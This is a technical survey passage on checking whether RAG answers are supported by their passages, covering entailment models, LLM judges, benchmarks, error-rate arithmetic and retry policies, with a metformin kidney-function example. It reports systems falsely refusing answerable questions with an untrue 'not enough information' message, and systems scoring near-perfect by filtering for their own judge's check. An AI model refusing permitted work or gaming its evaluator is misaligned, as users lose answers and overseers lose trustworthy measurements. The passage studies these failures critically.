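**Entailment models.** An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It should label the correct draft as supported and the other as contradicted, because it was trained on examples in which a negation reverses the relation. It also has to infer that 38 lies between 30 and 45. Keeping the range in the claim removes that step.

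Entailment models have more trouble when the evidence is spread out. Chu and colleagues trained two versions of the same model, one that judged sentence pairs separately and one that read the whole answer and its sources at once. Of 12 real contradictions that depended on more than one sentence, the pairwise version found none and the whole-answer version found 10. Entailment models can also mistake a related passage for support. In Jenkins and Cardei's live test, 54.5% of the claims that had no supporting passage were labelled as supported.

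**An LLM judge can be prompted to quote the evidence for its verdict.** Software then checks that the quoted words are in the passage, which exposes invented evidence. The judge can handle paraphrases, exceptions and simple arithmetic, and a reviewer can check the quotation quickly. But a real quotation may still not support the claim. For example, a judge could quote P2's limit of 30 to support starting the drug at 38. *The Warrant Gap* draws on argumentation theory for the principle that evidence must justify a claim, not just accompany it.

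**Exact rules.** Software can check a quotation by searching the passage for the same string of characters, and a number by comparing its value, unit and words such as "below". These rules give the same result every time and catch a misquoted dose that a model might overlook. But a rule that only looks for the draft's numbers in the passage would flag both metformin drafts, because P4 does not contain "38". It would also accept "contraindicated below 45", because 45 appears in P4. The coronavirus claim requires comparing values, since neither revision contains the number 40,626. To check a calculated figure, the software must redo the calculation, which matters most in finance.

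| Check | Main strength | Typical error | The two metformin drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap or embedding similarity | Fast and cheap; finds claims that are off topic | Accepts a reversed or altered fact | Almost the same score |
| Entailment model | Separates contradiction from missing evidence at low cost | Misses evidence spread over several sentences | Should separate them |
| LLM judge with quotation | Handles paraphrases and exceptions; easy to review | Quotes real text that doesn't support the claim | Should separate them |
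| Exact rules | Repeatable; finds altered quotations and numbers | Rejects valid inferences; ignores what a number refers to | Can't separate them by number alone |

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested similar methods on the same data. When the wrong answers came from other questions, a combination of embedding, entailment and word-level scores caught about 96% of them without a false alarm. ChatGPT wrote more plausible errors for a second test. With thresholds set to catch about 95% of these, embedding similarity and a single entailment model each flagged every correct answer, and a combination of two entailment models flagged 57%. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged 7% of correct answers but caught only 67% of the errors. Sinha estimates that at roughly that catch rate, embeddings would still flag about 78% of correct answers. The models are old, but as with sufficiency checks,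 testing only on easy errors would have been misleading.

Different checks can also disagree about the same text. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested whether search agents' final answers followed from their last reasoning step. String matching passed 80.8% of one agent's answers, while an entailment model passed 58.3%. For another agent, the figures were 45.2% and 72.6%. A builder can run exact rules on every quotation and number, use an entailment model on the remaining claims, and send disagreements and high-risk claims to an LLM judge.

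### PAVE: splitting the passages

In *PAVE*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the passages instead of the draft. Their system adds a check between retrieval and the final answer:

1. From the question *q* and the passages, a language model extracts *F*, a list of short facts that bear on the question. The most useful lists keep a rule, its condition and any exception as separate facts.
2. The model uses *F* to draft an answer *a* and a brief rationale *r*.
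3. A separate prompt gives a support score *s* = *S*(*q*, *F*, *a*, *r*) from 0 to 1.
4. If *s* reaches a fixed threshold τ, the system releases the draft. Otherwise the model revises it.

The list of facts from P4 should include the ban on metformin below 30, the advice against starting it between 30 and 45, and the separate rule for patients already taking it. A draft that recommends starting metformin at 38 should then get a low score and go to revision. The system keeps the facts, draft, rationale, score and final answer, so an auditor can see where an error began.

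Huang and colleagues tested PAVE with GPT-4o mini on 1,000 questions each from PubMedQA and SQuAD. PubMedQA contains biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, while the answers in SQuAD are short pieces of text from a passage. The retriever and the model stayed the same throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| System | PubMedQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 71.2 | 62.4 |
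| Extracted facts with importance weights | 69.8 | 47.7 |
| Support scoring on the original passages | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| Full PAVE | 73.3 | 95.1 |

On a larger set of 5,000 SQuAD questions, PAVE reached 92.8%. Scoring the draft against the original passages added only about a point on either dataset, so most of the SQuAD gain depended on extracting facts first. But none of the four systems extracted facts without also weighting or scoring, so the test can't show how much the revision step contributed.

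Some of the SQuAD gain may also come from shorter answers. When Huang and colleagues compared PAVE with the scoring-only system on 100 SQuAD questions, PAVE corrected 23 of that system's 25 errors and added one. The median answer also shrank from 71 tokens to 2, the same length as the reference answers. The grading accepted equivalent wording, but a short answer is less likely to include a mistake and is easier to mark correct. The gain on PubMedQA, where the answer is a single label, was only 2.1 points and could be partly chance. That dataset is closer to the clinician's question because its evidence may be inconclusive.

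PAVE has three weak points for a builder to fix. The scorer compares the draft with the extracted facts, so if the extraction drops the range from P4's advice, the scorer can't detect the loss. The scorer also gives the whole draft a single score, which could hide one bad claim among several good ones. Finally, the system releases a revised answer without scoring it again. The full process takes three model calls, or four with a revision.

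### Scoring an answer and a collection of answers

The simplest score is the share of claims supported, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. Citation scores are stricter because they ask whether the cited passages support the claim, even if another retrieved passage does. Motetti and colleagues define them for *N* claims, where claim *cᵢ* cites the set of sources *Rᵢ*. Let *f*(*cᵢ*, *Rᵢ*) be 1 if those sources together support the claim and 0 if they don't. Then

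citation recall = Σ *f*(*cᵢ*, *Rᵢ*) / *N*.

Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation is useful if the claim is supported and either the cited source supports it alone or the remaining sources would not support it.

Suppose the search returns P2, P3 and P4, and the answer contains these four claims:

| Claim | Cites | Do the cited passages support it? | Useful citations |
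|---|---|---|---|
| The label contraindicates metformin below an eGFR of 30. | P2, P4 | Yes | 2 |
| The label advises against starting it at an eGFR of 38. | P3, P4 | Yes | 1 |
| FDA ordered new labels in 2016. | P4 | No | 0 |
| Weaker kidneys clear metformin more slowly. | Nothing | No | 0 |

P3 supports the last claim even though the answer doesn't cite it, so the passages support three of the four claims, or 75%. Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations are useful, so citation precision is 60%.

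In Wyvern's reports, checking and revising the claims raised citation recall from 60.9% to 73.8% and precision from 67.2% to 75.5%. Among claims with citations, recall rose from 84.3% to 94.6%. Part of the improvement may come from deleting claims, because removing an unsupported claim raises recall even if the reader needed a corrected version.

The claim-level error rate is the share of all claims that are unsupported, whether the passages contradict them or just don't establish them. The strict version counts only contradictions. In the four-claim answer, the ordinary rate is 25% and the strict rate is zero. *SAGE* (2026), a system for reading ancient Chinese documents, has its evaluator report the unsupported and contradicted rates separately. This is good practice because the strict rate can be zero even when an answer is full of unsourced statements.

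The answer-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, and it also has a strict version that counts only answers with a contradiction. It can be much higher than the claim-level rate. If a proportion *p* of claims is unsupported and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. It is about 10% for answers with five claims and about 64% for answers with 50. To keep the rate for 20-claim answers below 5%, the builder would have to cut the claim-level rate to about 0.26%, or one claim in 390.

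If a quarter of the unsupported claims are contradictions, the strict claim-level rate is 0.5%, and about 10% of 20-claim answers contain a contradiction. A vendor could therefore correctly report an error rate of 0.5%, 2%, 10% or 33% for the same system, depending on how it defines the rate.

Errors are often not independent, because one misread passage can lead to several unsupported claims in the same answer. If 2% of claims are unsupported and each answer has 20 claims, the share of answers with an unsupported claim could be as low as 2%, if every claim in those answers is unsupported, or as high as 40%, if no answer has more than one. An auditor should therefore count the affected answers directly.

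The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the evaluator wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent, it will hold back about a third of the 20-claim answers in which every claim is supported.

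## Measuring how often the evaluator is right

A false-alarm rate of 2% would be very good by current standards. On LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for claim checkers, one of the best systems wrongly rejects 18% of supported claims and accepts 23% of unsupported ones. A single score combines these two error rates, so a builder needs to see them separately to decide whether an evaluator is good enough.

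### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

Each item in the benchmark has a claim, a document and a human label of "supported" or "not supported". The checker doesn't search for anything, so the test covers only grounding. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, experts labelled the items in all 11 datasets, which include news summaries, meeting summaries and answers from RAG systems.

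The test portion has 29,320 claims, of which 22,832 are supported. A checker that accepted everything would therefore be right 77.9% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the benchmark uses balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected).

The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, so an evaluator that accepts every claim scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The leaderboard calculates this score for each dataset and averages the 11 results with equal weight, although RAGTruth has 16,371 claims and the smallest dataset has 358. AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, has only 57 unsupported claims, so a different verdict on one of them moves the overall average by 0.08 points.

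### GauntletScore and its readers

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a commercial system, sold by their company, that scored 79.51%. This was above every average on the leaderboard on 15 November 2026, the highest of which was nimble-v4-max's 79.45%. The two systems are effectively tied, because the 0.06-point lead is smaller than the effect of one AggreFact-CNN claim and GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%.

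GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and puts questions about them to models from three providers, which Hobbs and Hinson call readers. Readers A and B are decision models, which pick from a fixed set of answers and return a probability without writing any text. Reader C is a slower general-purpose model, and the system consults it unless A and B both confidently find the claim supported. The software starts with even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies them by a factor for each answer:

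odds = 1 × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ.

A factor above 1 favours the claim and a factor below 1 counts against it. The rule caps every factor, counts evidence from the same origin once, and accepts a contradiction only if two readers agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson finalised the rule before the test, using the benchmark's separate development claims.

On the full test, GauntletScore beat Reader A by 1.66 points and Reader B by 2.17. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.00% and Reader C alone scored 79.63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GauntletScore also needed Reader C for about four claims in five. Its clearer advantage is that it stores every reader's answers, so an auditor can trace a verdict.

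Reader A accepted 89.1% of supported claims and rejected 66.6% of unsupported ones, while GauntletScore accepted 81.9% and rejected 77.2%. GauntletScore is therefore stricter and slightly better overall, but a builder who mostly wants to avoid rejecting supported claims might prefer Reader A.

### Small checkers and their cost

Small trained models come close to these scores. The table gives balanced accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact test claims.

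| Checker | Size | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion parameters | 79.5% |
| ThinknCheck-Science | 1 billion | 79.2% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Not listed | 78.7% |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o, without examples in the prompt | Not listed | 75.9% |

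In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 to write a short rationale before its verdict. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training rationales. The same model trained to give only a verdict scored 57.5%. Prompting the untrained model to reason step by step lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%.

ThinknCheck's training examples came from the benchmark's development claims, so it was trained on the same 11 kinds of data it was tested on. Rao and colleagues had also dropped about a fifth of those examples because GPT-4o-mini's label differed from the human label, which probably removed many hard cases. On SciFact's scientific claims, which ThinknCheck had not trained on, its balanced accuracy fell to 64.7%, though MiniCheck scored only 50.0%. On claims that required arithmetic, ThinknCheck was right 52.2% of the time, barely better than guessing.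 Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic training examples produced ThinknCheck-Science, which reached 61.0% on the arithmetic claims.

LLM-AggreFact puts the cost of checking the benchmark at up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on the builder's own hardware. Those prices are old, but a wide price gap remains. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, a decision model, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 of the development claims. Jev cost about $0.05 per 1,000 claims and Astra $8.93. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's.

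Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14.1%. But Astra rejected more of the supported claims, about 27% compared with Jev's 18%.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

An evaluator's correct verdict can be scored as an error if the benchmark label is wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They found 117 mislabelled items (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). In one ambiguous case, a model accepted a claim because it took "Red Devils" and "United" to mean the same football club. A reader who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have rejected the claim.

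Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and ranked nine checkers again. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, and three larger reasoning models each moved up one. Before the correction, MiniCheck led OpenAI's o1 by 73.4 to 72.7 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Afterwards, o1 led by 85.4 to 81.2.

The method may have exaggerated the change. People inspected an item only if at least one of four large language models had disagreed with its label and three LLM judges had found the reasoning sound, so nobody checked wrong labels that all four models agreed with. Two people confirmed each correction, but the corrections could still favour checkers that resemble those four models. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying the combined 16% to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the items.

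Seo and colleagues' results still cast some doubt on GauntletScore's largest lead over Reader A, 9.3 points on AggreFact-CNN, where GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims and Reader A caught 21. In their sample from that dataset, correcting labels and removing ambiguous items reduced the number of items labelled unsupported from 47 to 21, the steepest drop among the 14 sources. Without AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore's overall lead over Reader A shrinks from 1.66 to 0.90 points.

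### Removing the evidence

A checker can also give the right verdict without using the document, because it learned the fact in training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. The checker read a claim and a set of sentences, gave a verdict and cited the sentences it had relied on. Their software then deleted the cited sentences and ran the checker again, for four rounds. A checker that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" after the first deletion.

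If *a*ᵣ is the share of original labels that the checker still gives after round *r*, and *R* is the number of rounds, the three measures are:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁ / *a*₀

end-state retention = 1 − *a*_R / *a*₀

ideal offset = 1 − (1/*R*) Σ *a*ᵣ

The sum covers rounds 1 to *R*. Higher values are better for all three, despite the name of the second. The results below are percentages for FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles.

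| Checker | Accuracy with all the evidence | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Llama, standard fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama, REAL training | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

The fine-tuned model was the most accurate and depended least on the evidence. It kept about 89% of its accuracy after the first deletion. It may have answered from memory, but another sentence may also still have supported the claim. In addition, the training examples always included the evidence, so the model had never learned when to answer "not enough information".

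REAL, the training method that Deng and colleagues propose, shows the model each claim with and without its evidence and teaches it to abstain when the evidence is missing. This is very close to what the test measures, but the behaviour also carried over to three datasets that were not used in training. But on one of them, a set of climate claims, accuracy was lower than with standard fine-tuning, at 74.9% compared with 84.5%.

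In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) withheld the evidence for 300 real-world claims and supplied only passages written for other claims. Their checkers still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims.

A builder can run the same test on metformin by deleting P4 and asking the evaluator whether the remaining passages support the claim that the label advises against starting the drug at an eGFR of 38. If the evaluator still returns "supported", it is probably relying on memory, and it might keep approving the claim after FDA changes the label.

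### How many flags are correct

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 claims, 5% of them unsupported, and correctly judges 80% of the supported claims and 80% of the unsupported ones. It catches 40 of the 50 unsupported claims and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 190 of the 950 supported claims. Reviewers therefore receive 230 flagged claims, of which only 40, or 17%, are unsupported.

In general, if *b* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *c* the share of those that the evaluator catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

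share of flags that are correct = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that *c* and *f* can carry over from one collection to another, but the share of correct flags can't. In the table, the evaluator is right 80% of the time on each class, and only *b* changes. The mix in the second row is close to that in LLM-AggreFact.

| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct | Missed |
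|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 100 |
| 220 | 332 | 176 | 53% | 44 |
| 50 | 230 | 40 | 17% | 10 |
| 10 | 206 | 8 | 4% | 2 |

On RAGTruth, GauntletScore had a balanced accuracy of 87.8%, but only about a third of its flags were correct because just 7.8% of the claims are unsupported. Its published rates imply about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false alarms. Compared with Reader A, it caught about 150 more unsupported claims and raised nearly 1,200 more false alarms.

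Each false alarm takes someone's time. Seo and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes per item. At that speed, reviewing 230 flags takes about 15 hours, or 23 minutes for each real error found. Catching 90% of the unsupported claims instead of 80% would add 5 correct flags, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 95 false ones. The evaluator would need a false-alarm rate of about 4% for half its flags to be correct.

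Review time can also matter more than the price of the model. At Do Rosario and Atef's rates, Astra would cost about $9 more than Jev on these 1,000 claims and let through about 7 unsupported claims instead of 12. But it would also raise about 80 more false alarms, adding more than five hours of review.

A threshold that maximises balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, however rare unsupported claims are. The threshold should instead depend on how much harm a missed error could do and how many flags reviewers can handle. *HalluPeer* (2026) shows how much models can differ in missed errors and flags. Experts had identified hallucinations in 20 of its 1,161 real peer reviews. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B model flagged 272 reviews and caught all 20. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, so a person would have had to read only about 20 reviews, about 250 fewer than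 with the Qwen model.

Giving the evaluator search tools doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models detect fabricated citations. Access to citation databases raised the share of fabricated citations GPT-5.1 caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a citation as soon as one lookup found no match. If 2% of citations were fabricated, only about 4% of its flags would be correct, with or without the databases.

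### Errors shared with the generator

The worked example assumes that the evaluator catches 80% of this generator's errors. It may catch fewer if the two models misread passages in the same way. For example, both might take P2's ban below an eGFR of 30 as permission at 38. If the evaluator caught only half of the errors, it would miss 25 instead of 10. It would also raise slightly fewer flags, so reviewers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

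Evidence is mixed on whether models are lenient towards their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, six models judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own, even after a statistical adjustment for each model's overall leniency. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also reports smaller gains when a model checks its own answers or those of a model from the same family, because it accepts more wrong answers. But *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which had several judges read the same RAG answers, attributes an apparent same-model effect to a mismatch between the labels and the judges' task.

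Models from different developers can share errors too. Do Rosario and Atef found that Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 claims, about three times the 21.6 expected if their errors were independent. To measure this overlap, let *c*_obs be the share of claims on which two checkers are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp the share expected from their accuracies alone. Then

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

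Jev and Astra were both right or both wrong on 84.8% of claims. With accuracies of 79.8% and 78.4%, they would have matched in this way on 66.9% of claims if their errors were independent, so κ is 0.54. A κ of 0 would mean that their errors overlapped no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 would mean that they were wrong on exactly the same claims.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends measuring shared errors on the generator's own mistakes. If the overlap is large, repeating the check adds little, and the builder should change the model family, the source of evidence or the kind of tool. Changing the model family may not be enough. Pavlíček and colleagues had one model propose findings and another audit them, then compared the verdicts with those of a single judge. Replacing a Qwen auditor with a Gemma one did not make the verdicts more accurate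 or more independent of that judge. A lookup in a second source or an exact numerical rule is probably better at catching errors that language models share.

### Scoring a system with its own check

Suppose the system in the worked example withholds all 230 flagged claims and releases the other 770, of which 760 (98.7%) are supported. If the builder scores the released claims with the same evaluator, and it repeats its verdicts, it will rate 100% of them as supported. An evaluator that accepted claims at random would also produce a score of 100%, as long as it repeated its verdicts.

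In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately built this problem into a report-writing system. Before assembling a report, the system discarded sentences that failed the citation check used by the LLM judge that would later score the report. They also tried giving the system the list of key facts the judge would look for. They found that a system with such inside knowledge can reach near-perfect scores.

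The same problem can make a judge unreliable even if it once agreed with people. Dietz and colleagues cite earlier work that compared how humans and UMBRELA, an LLM judge of relevance, ranked systems. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree and equals 1 when their order is identical, was 0.89 for ordinary systems. It fell to 0.63 once the systems used UMBRELA themselves, and to 0.38 among the top ten.

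Using the judge inside the system can still improve the answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) confirms that re-ranking with UMBRELA helped, but UMBRELA's scores exaggerated the benefit. One system that included an LLM judge scored 0.81 when UMBRELA judged it and 0.63 when people did.

Training can create the same loop. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), MiniCheck filters some of the training data, supplies the labels for an alternative filter, and scores the finished models. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the models learning to write claims that MiniCheck accepts. A builder can use any check to filter answers, but needs human labels, or at least a different check, to score the answers that pass.

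### A test plan

1. Collect real questions, passages and hidden drafts from the system, including the drafts it rejected. Have two people who know the subject label each claim as supported, contradicted, not established or ambiguous. Published scores are a poor substitute for local cases. In *HalluDetect* (2025), two ready-made checkers caught 97% to 98% of the errors in a legal chatbot's text, but only 28% to 31% of their flags were correct, partly because they flagged ordinary questions and suggestions.

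2. Keep one random sample with the natural mix of claims, to estimate how many are unsupported in normal use. Build a second set with many more unsupported claims, since a random sample of 1,000 may contain only 50. Use the generator's own errors where possible. Score planted errors, such as a dropped "not" or a changed eGFR range, separately, along with cases in which the deciding passage is missing.

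3. Choose the threshold on one set of claims and measure the results on another. When Do Rosario and Atef tuned a combination of Jev and Astra on the claims they scored it on, balanced accuracy was 75.8%. With separate claims for tuning, it was 74.1%.

4. Report false accepts, false alarms and abstentions separately, then use the natural share of unsupported claims to calculate the number of flags per day. Counting abstentions matters because a cautious model can look worse than it is. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, a 27-billion-parameter judge gave 156 correct verdicts and a 9-billion-parameter one gave 186, but the larger judge was right more often when it did decide.

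5. Give a 95% confidence interval for each rate. If the evaluator catches 40 of 50 unsupported claims, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. With 400 such claims, the margin shrinks to about 4 points either way. Even if it catches all 50, it could still be missing up to about 6%. Claims from the same answer often fail together, so calculate the intervals by resampling whole answers.

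6. Compare two evaluators on the same claims, and run each more than once with the passages in a different order. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, the single judge and a majority vote over five shuffled readings differed in correctness on 8% of claims.

7. Repeat the test whenever the generator changes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger generators make fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and that checkers find the remaining ones harder to catch. An upgrade can therefore reduce the number of errors while raising the share that the evaluator misses.

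## Deciding whether to answer, search again, revise or refuse

Once a builder knows how often the evaluator is wrong, they can decide whether each verdict should lead the system to release the draft, search again, revise, refuse, or hand the question to a person. The right action depends on whether the fault is in the passages or the draft. A draft that misstates a good passage needs revision rather than another search, but revision can't supply a fact that the passages lack.

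| What the evaluator finds | What the system does | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The passages are sufficient and support every claim | Releases the answer | |
| The passages lack something the question needs | Searches for the missing item | Answers the parts it can support and names the gap, or refuses |
| The passages hold the answer, but the draft contradicts them or adds to them | Revises the draft and checks it again | Refuses |
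| Passages conflict, and neither date nor authority settles it | Sends the question to a person | Reports the conflict |
| The evaluator's reply is incomplete or contradicts itself | Runs the check again | Sends the question to a person |

If the clinician's search returns only P2, the system should search again. If it returns P4 and the draft calls metformin contraindicated at an eGFR of 38, the system should revise the draft. If the collection holds both P1 and P4 with no record of the FDA's 2016 change, a person should decide. The system needs the result of the sufficiency check to choose between searching and revising, because a verdict of "not established" could be due to either the evidence or the draft.

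Every retry loop needs a limit, both to control cost and because each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Suppose the passages can't answer the question, so every draft is wrong, and the evaluator accepts 20% of wrong drafts. If the system keeps rewriting until a draft passes, and the evaluator's mistakes are independent, the chance of releasing a wrong answer within *n* drafts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 20% for one draft, 36% for two and 67% for five. Real drafts resemble one another, so the risk would probably grow more slowly in practice.

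### CiteGuard-RAG's single retry

Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, describe a system that allows exactly one retry:

1. The system searches by keyword and by embedding, removes near-duplicates, and passes at most four passages to the generator.
2. If the evidence is insufficient, it refuses with a fixed sentence. The published algorithm gives no criterion for this step.
3. Otherwise, the generator writes a hidden draft with citations.
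4. The evaluator checks each sentence. Its citation must point to a retrieved passage, and the sentence must be similar enough to that passage.
5. If the draft fails, the generator receives the results of the check and writes one new draft. If that fails too, the system refuses.

The system also retries when it drafts a refusal despite strong evidence. But it never searches again, so if P4 is missing, the second draft is based on no more evidence than the first.

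The pass mark in step 4 is very low. A sentence passes if at least 10% of its words appear in the cited passage, or if the two have an embedding similarity of at least 0.40. A ten-word sentence can therefore pass with one matching word. The metformin draft without the "not" would pass easily, since its word overlap was 0.89. Barua and colleagues chose these thresholds in pilot runs to avoid rejecting valid paraphrases.

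They tested the system on their own questions about 18 housing-law documents, on PrivacyQA (questions about privacy policies) and on CUAD (finding clauses in contracts).

| Result | Housing law | PrivacyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Relevant evidence found | 99.1% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Answer accuracy | 98.3% | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| Answerable questions refused | 1.8% | 18.7% | 56.0% |
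| Unanswerable questions refused | 96.4% | 76.5% | 92.0% |
| Responses with unsupported claims | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Responses that failed the dataset's broader criteria | Not given separately | 22% | 26% |

The 0% for housing law counts only errors that the system's own validation criteria can detect, so a figure near zero is almost guaranteed. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out legal or factual errors. The definition makes a large difference on PrivacyQA, where no responses counted as unsupported but 22% failed the broader criteria. Some of those responses may have been acceptable, because the reference answers are long policy extracts that a short correct answer can fail to match.

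Accuracy on the housing questions reportedly fell from 98.3% to 8.7% when the gate was switched off, although the search results were equally good. But the gate had triggered a new draft on only 0.9% of questions, so nearly all first drafts were already passing, and removing it should have changed very few answers. The two runs probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the scoring.

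The comparisons used to choose the search settings are also doubtful, because Barua and colleagues apparently scored the rejected settings and the final system on different sets of questions. Every percentage for the rejected settings corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 65, but the final system's percentages don't.

On CUAD, the search always found the relevant clause, yet the system refused 14 of the 25 answerable questions. When it refuses, it shows a fixed message saying that the document doesn't contain enough information, which was false in all 14 cases. A user who believed the message would stop looking for the clause.

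### Refusals with the evidence in hand

A false refusal can come from the evaluator's judgement or from a rule that overrides it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by saving the passages, the judge's first verdict and the final verdict for 293 claims. Of these, 193 concerned facts in Wikipedia and came from the datasets FEVER and FEVER 2.0, while 100 were real-world claims from AVeriTeC. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 judged each claim from at most eight passages.

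The first tests used small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used. One search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Even so, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but a validation rule replaced that verdict with "not enough information".

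The table covers every verdict that the rules replaced, including those on claims for which "not enough information" was correct.

| Rule | What it requires | Verdicts replaced | Had been right | Became right | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | The judge marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as its verdict, with confidence of 0.6 or more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
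| Attribution review | If the claim has a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call confirms who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflict declaration | The verdict is "conflicting evidence" if, and only if, passages point both ways | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage | For a "supported" verdict, the judge reports that the evidence covers the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attribution review did the most damage, partly because a list of words triggered it. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered a review because "states" was treated as a verb. The rule also blocked a correct refutation of a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date, although nobody was being quoted. On AVeriTeC, the four rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66, but would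 never have identified a true claim.

The stance alignment rule caught a real fault but responded badly, because it could only abstain. In one case, the judge correctly reasoned that the passage refuted the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but entered "supported" as its verdict. In all five cases of this kind, taking the verdict from the judge's passage-by-passage markings would have given the right answer. With ten different judges, the same repair would have worked in 19 of 27 cases, which is too unreliable for medicine. Running the check again is safer than abstaining at once or reversing the verdict automatically.

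The judge's abstentions seem to reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. It didn't infer that a film described as science fiction isn't a horror film, or that a story from a satirical site is false. In other cases it didn't do simple arithmetic. Claude proposed these categories from the saved replies, and no person validated them independently. The abstention on the film is defensible, since a film can belong to both genres. The clinician's question needs the same strictness, because "not contraindicated" doesn't mean "recommended". A builder should therefore write down which inferences the evaluator may make before counting its abstentions as errors.

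All ten judges abstained too often by the annotators' standard. Given identical passages, they ended with "not enough information" on between 17 and 82 of 215 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The larger Qwen models abstained on more of these claims than the 9-billion-parameter one. For seven of the ten judges, the rules removed more correct verdicts than they added. One judge lost a net 15, mostly because it tended to report low coverage. In this comparison, Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the passages held the complete evidence, so some abstentions may have been justified. But the effect of a rule clearly depends on the judge, so a builder who changes the model has to measure the rules' effect again.

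### When another search doesn't help

Pavlíček and colleagues also compared a single search with four ways of searching further. A gate prompted the model to assess whether the evidence was enough and what was missing. A ledger listed questions to settle. A dependency controller used each answer to form the next query, and a tool agent chose its own searches. In the small collections, these methods used about two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, without a consistent gain. The dependency controller lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points, partly because any malformed intermediate reply counted as a failure.

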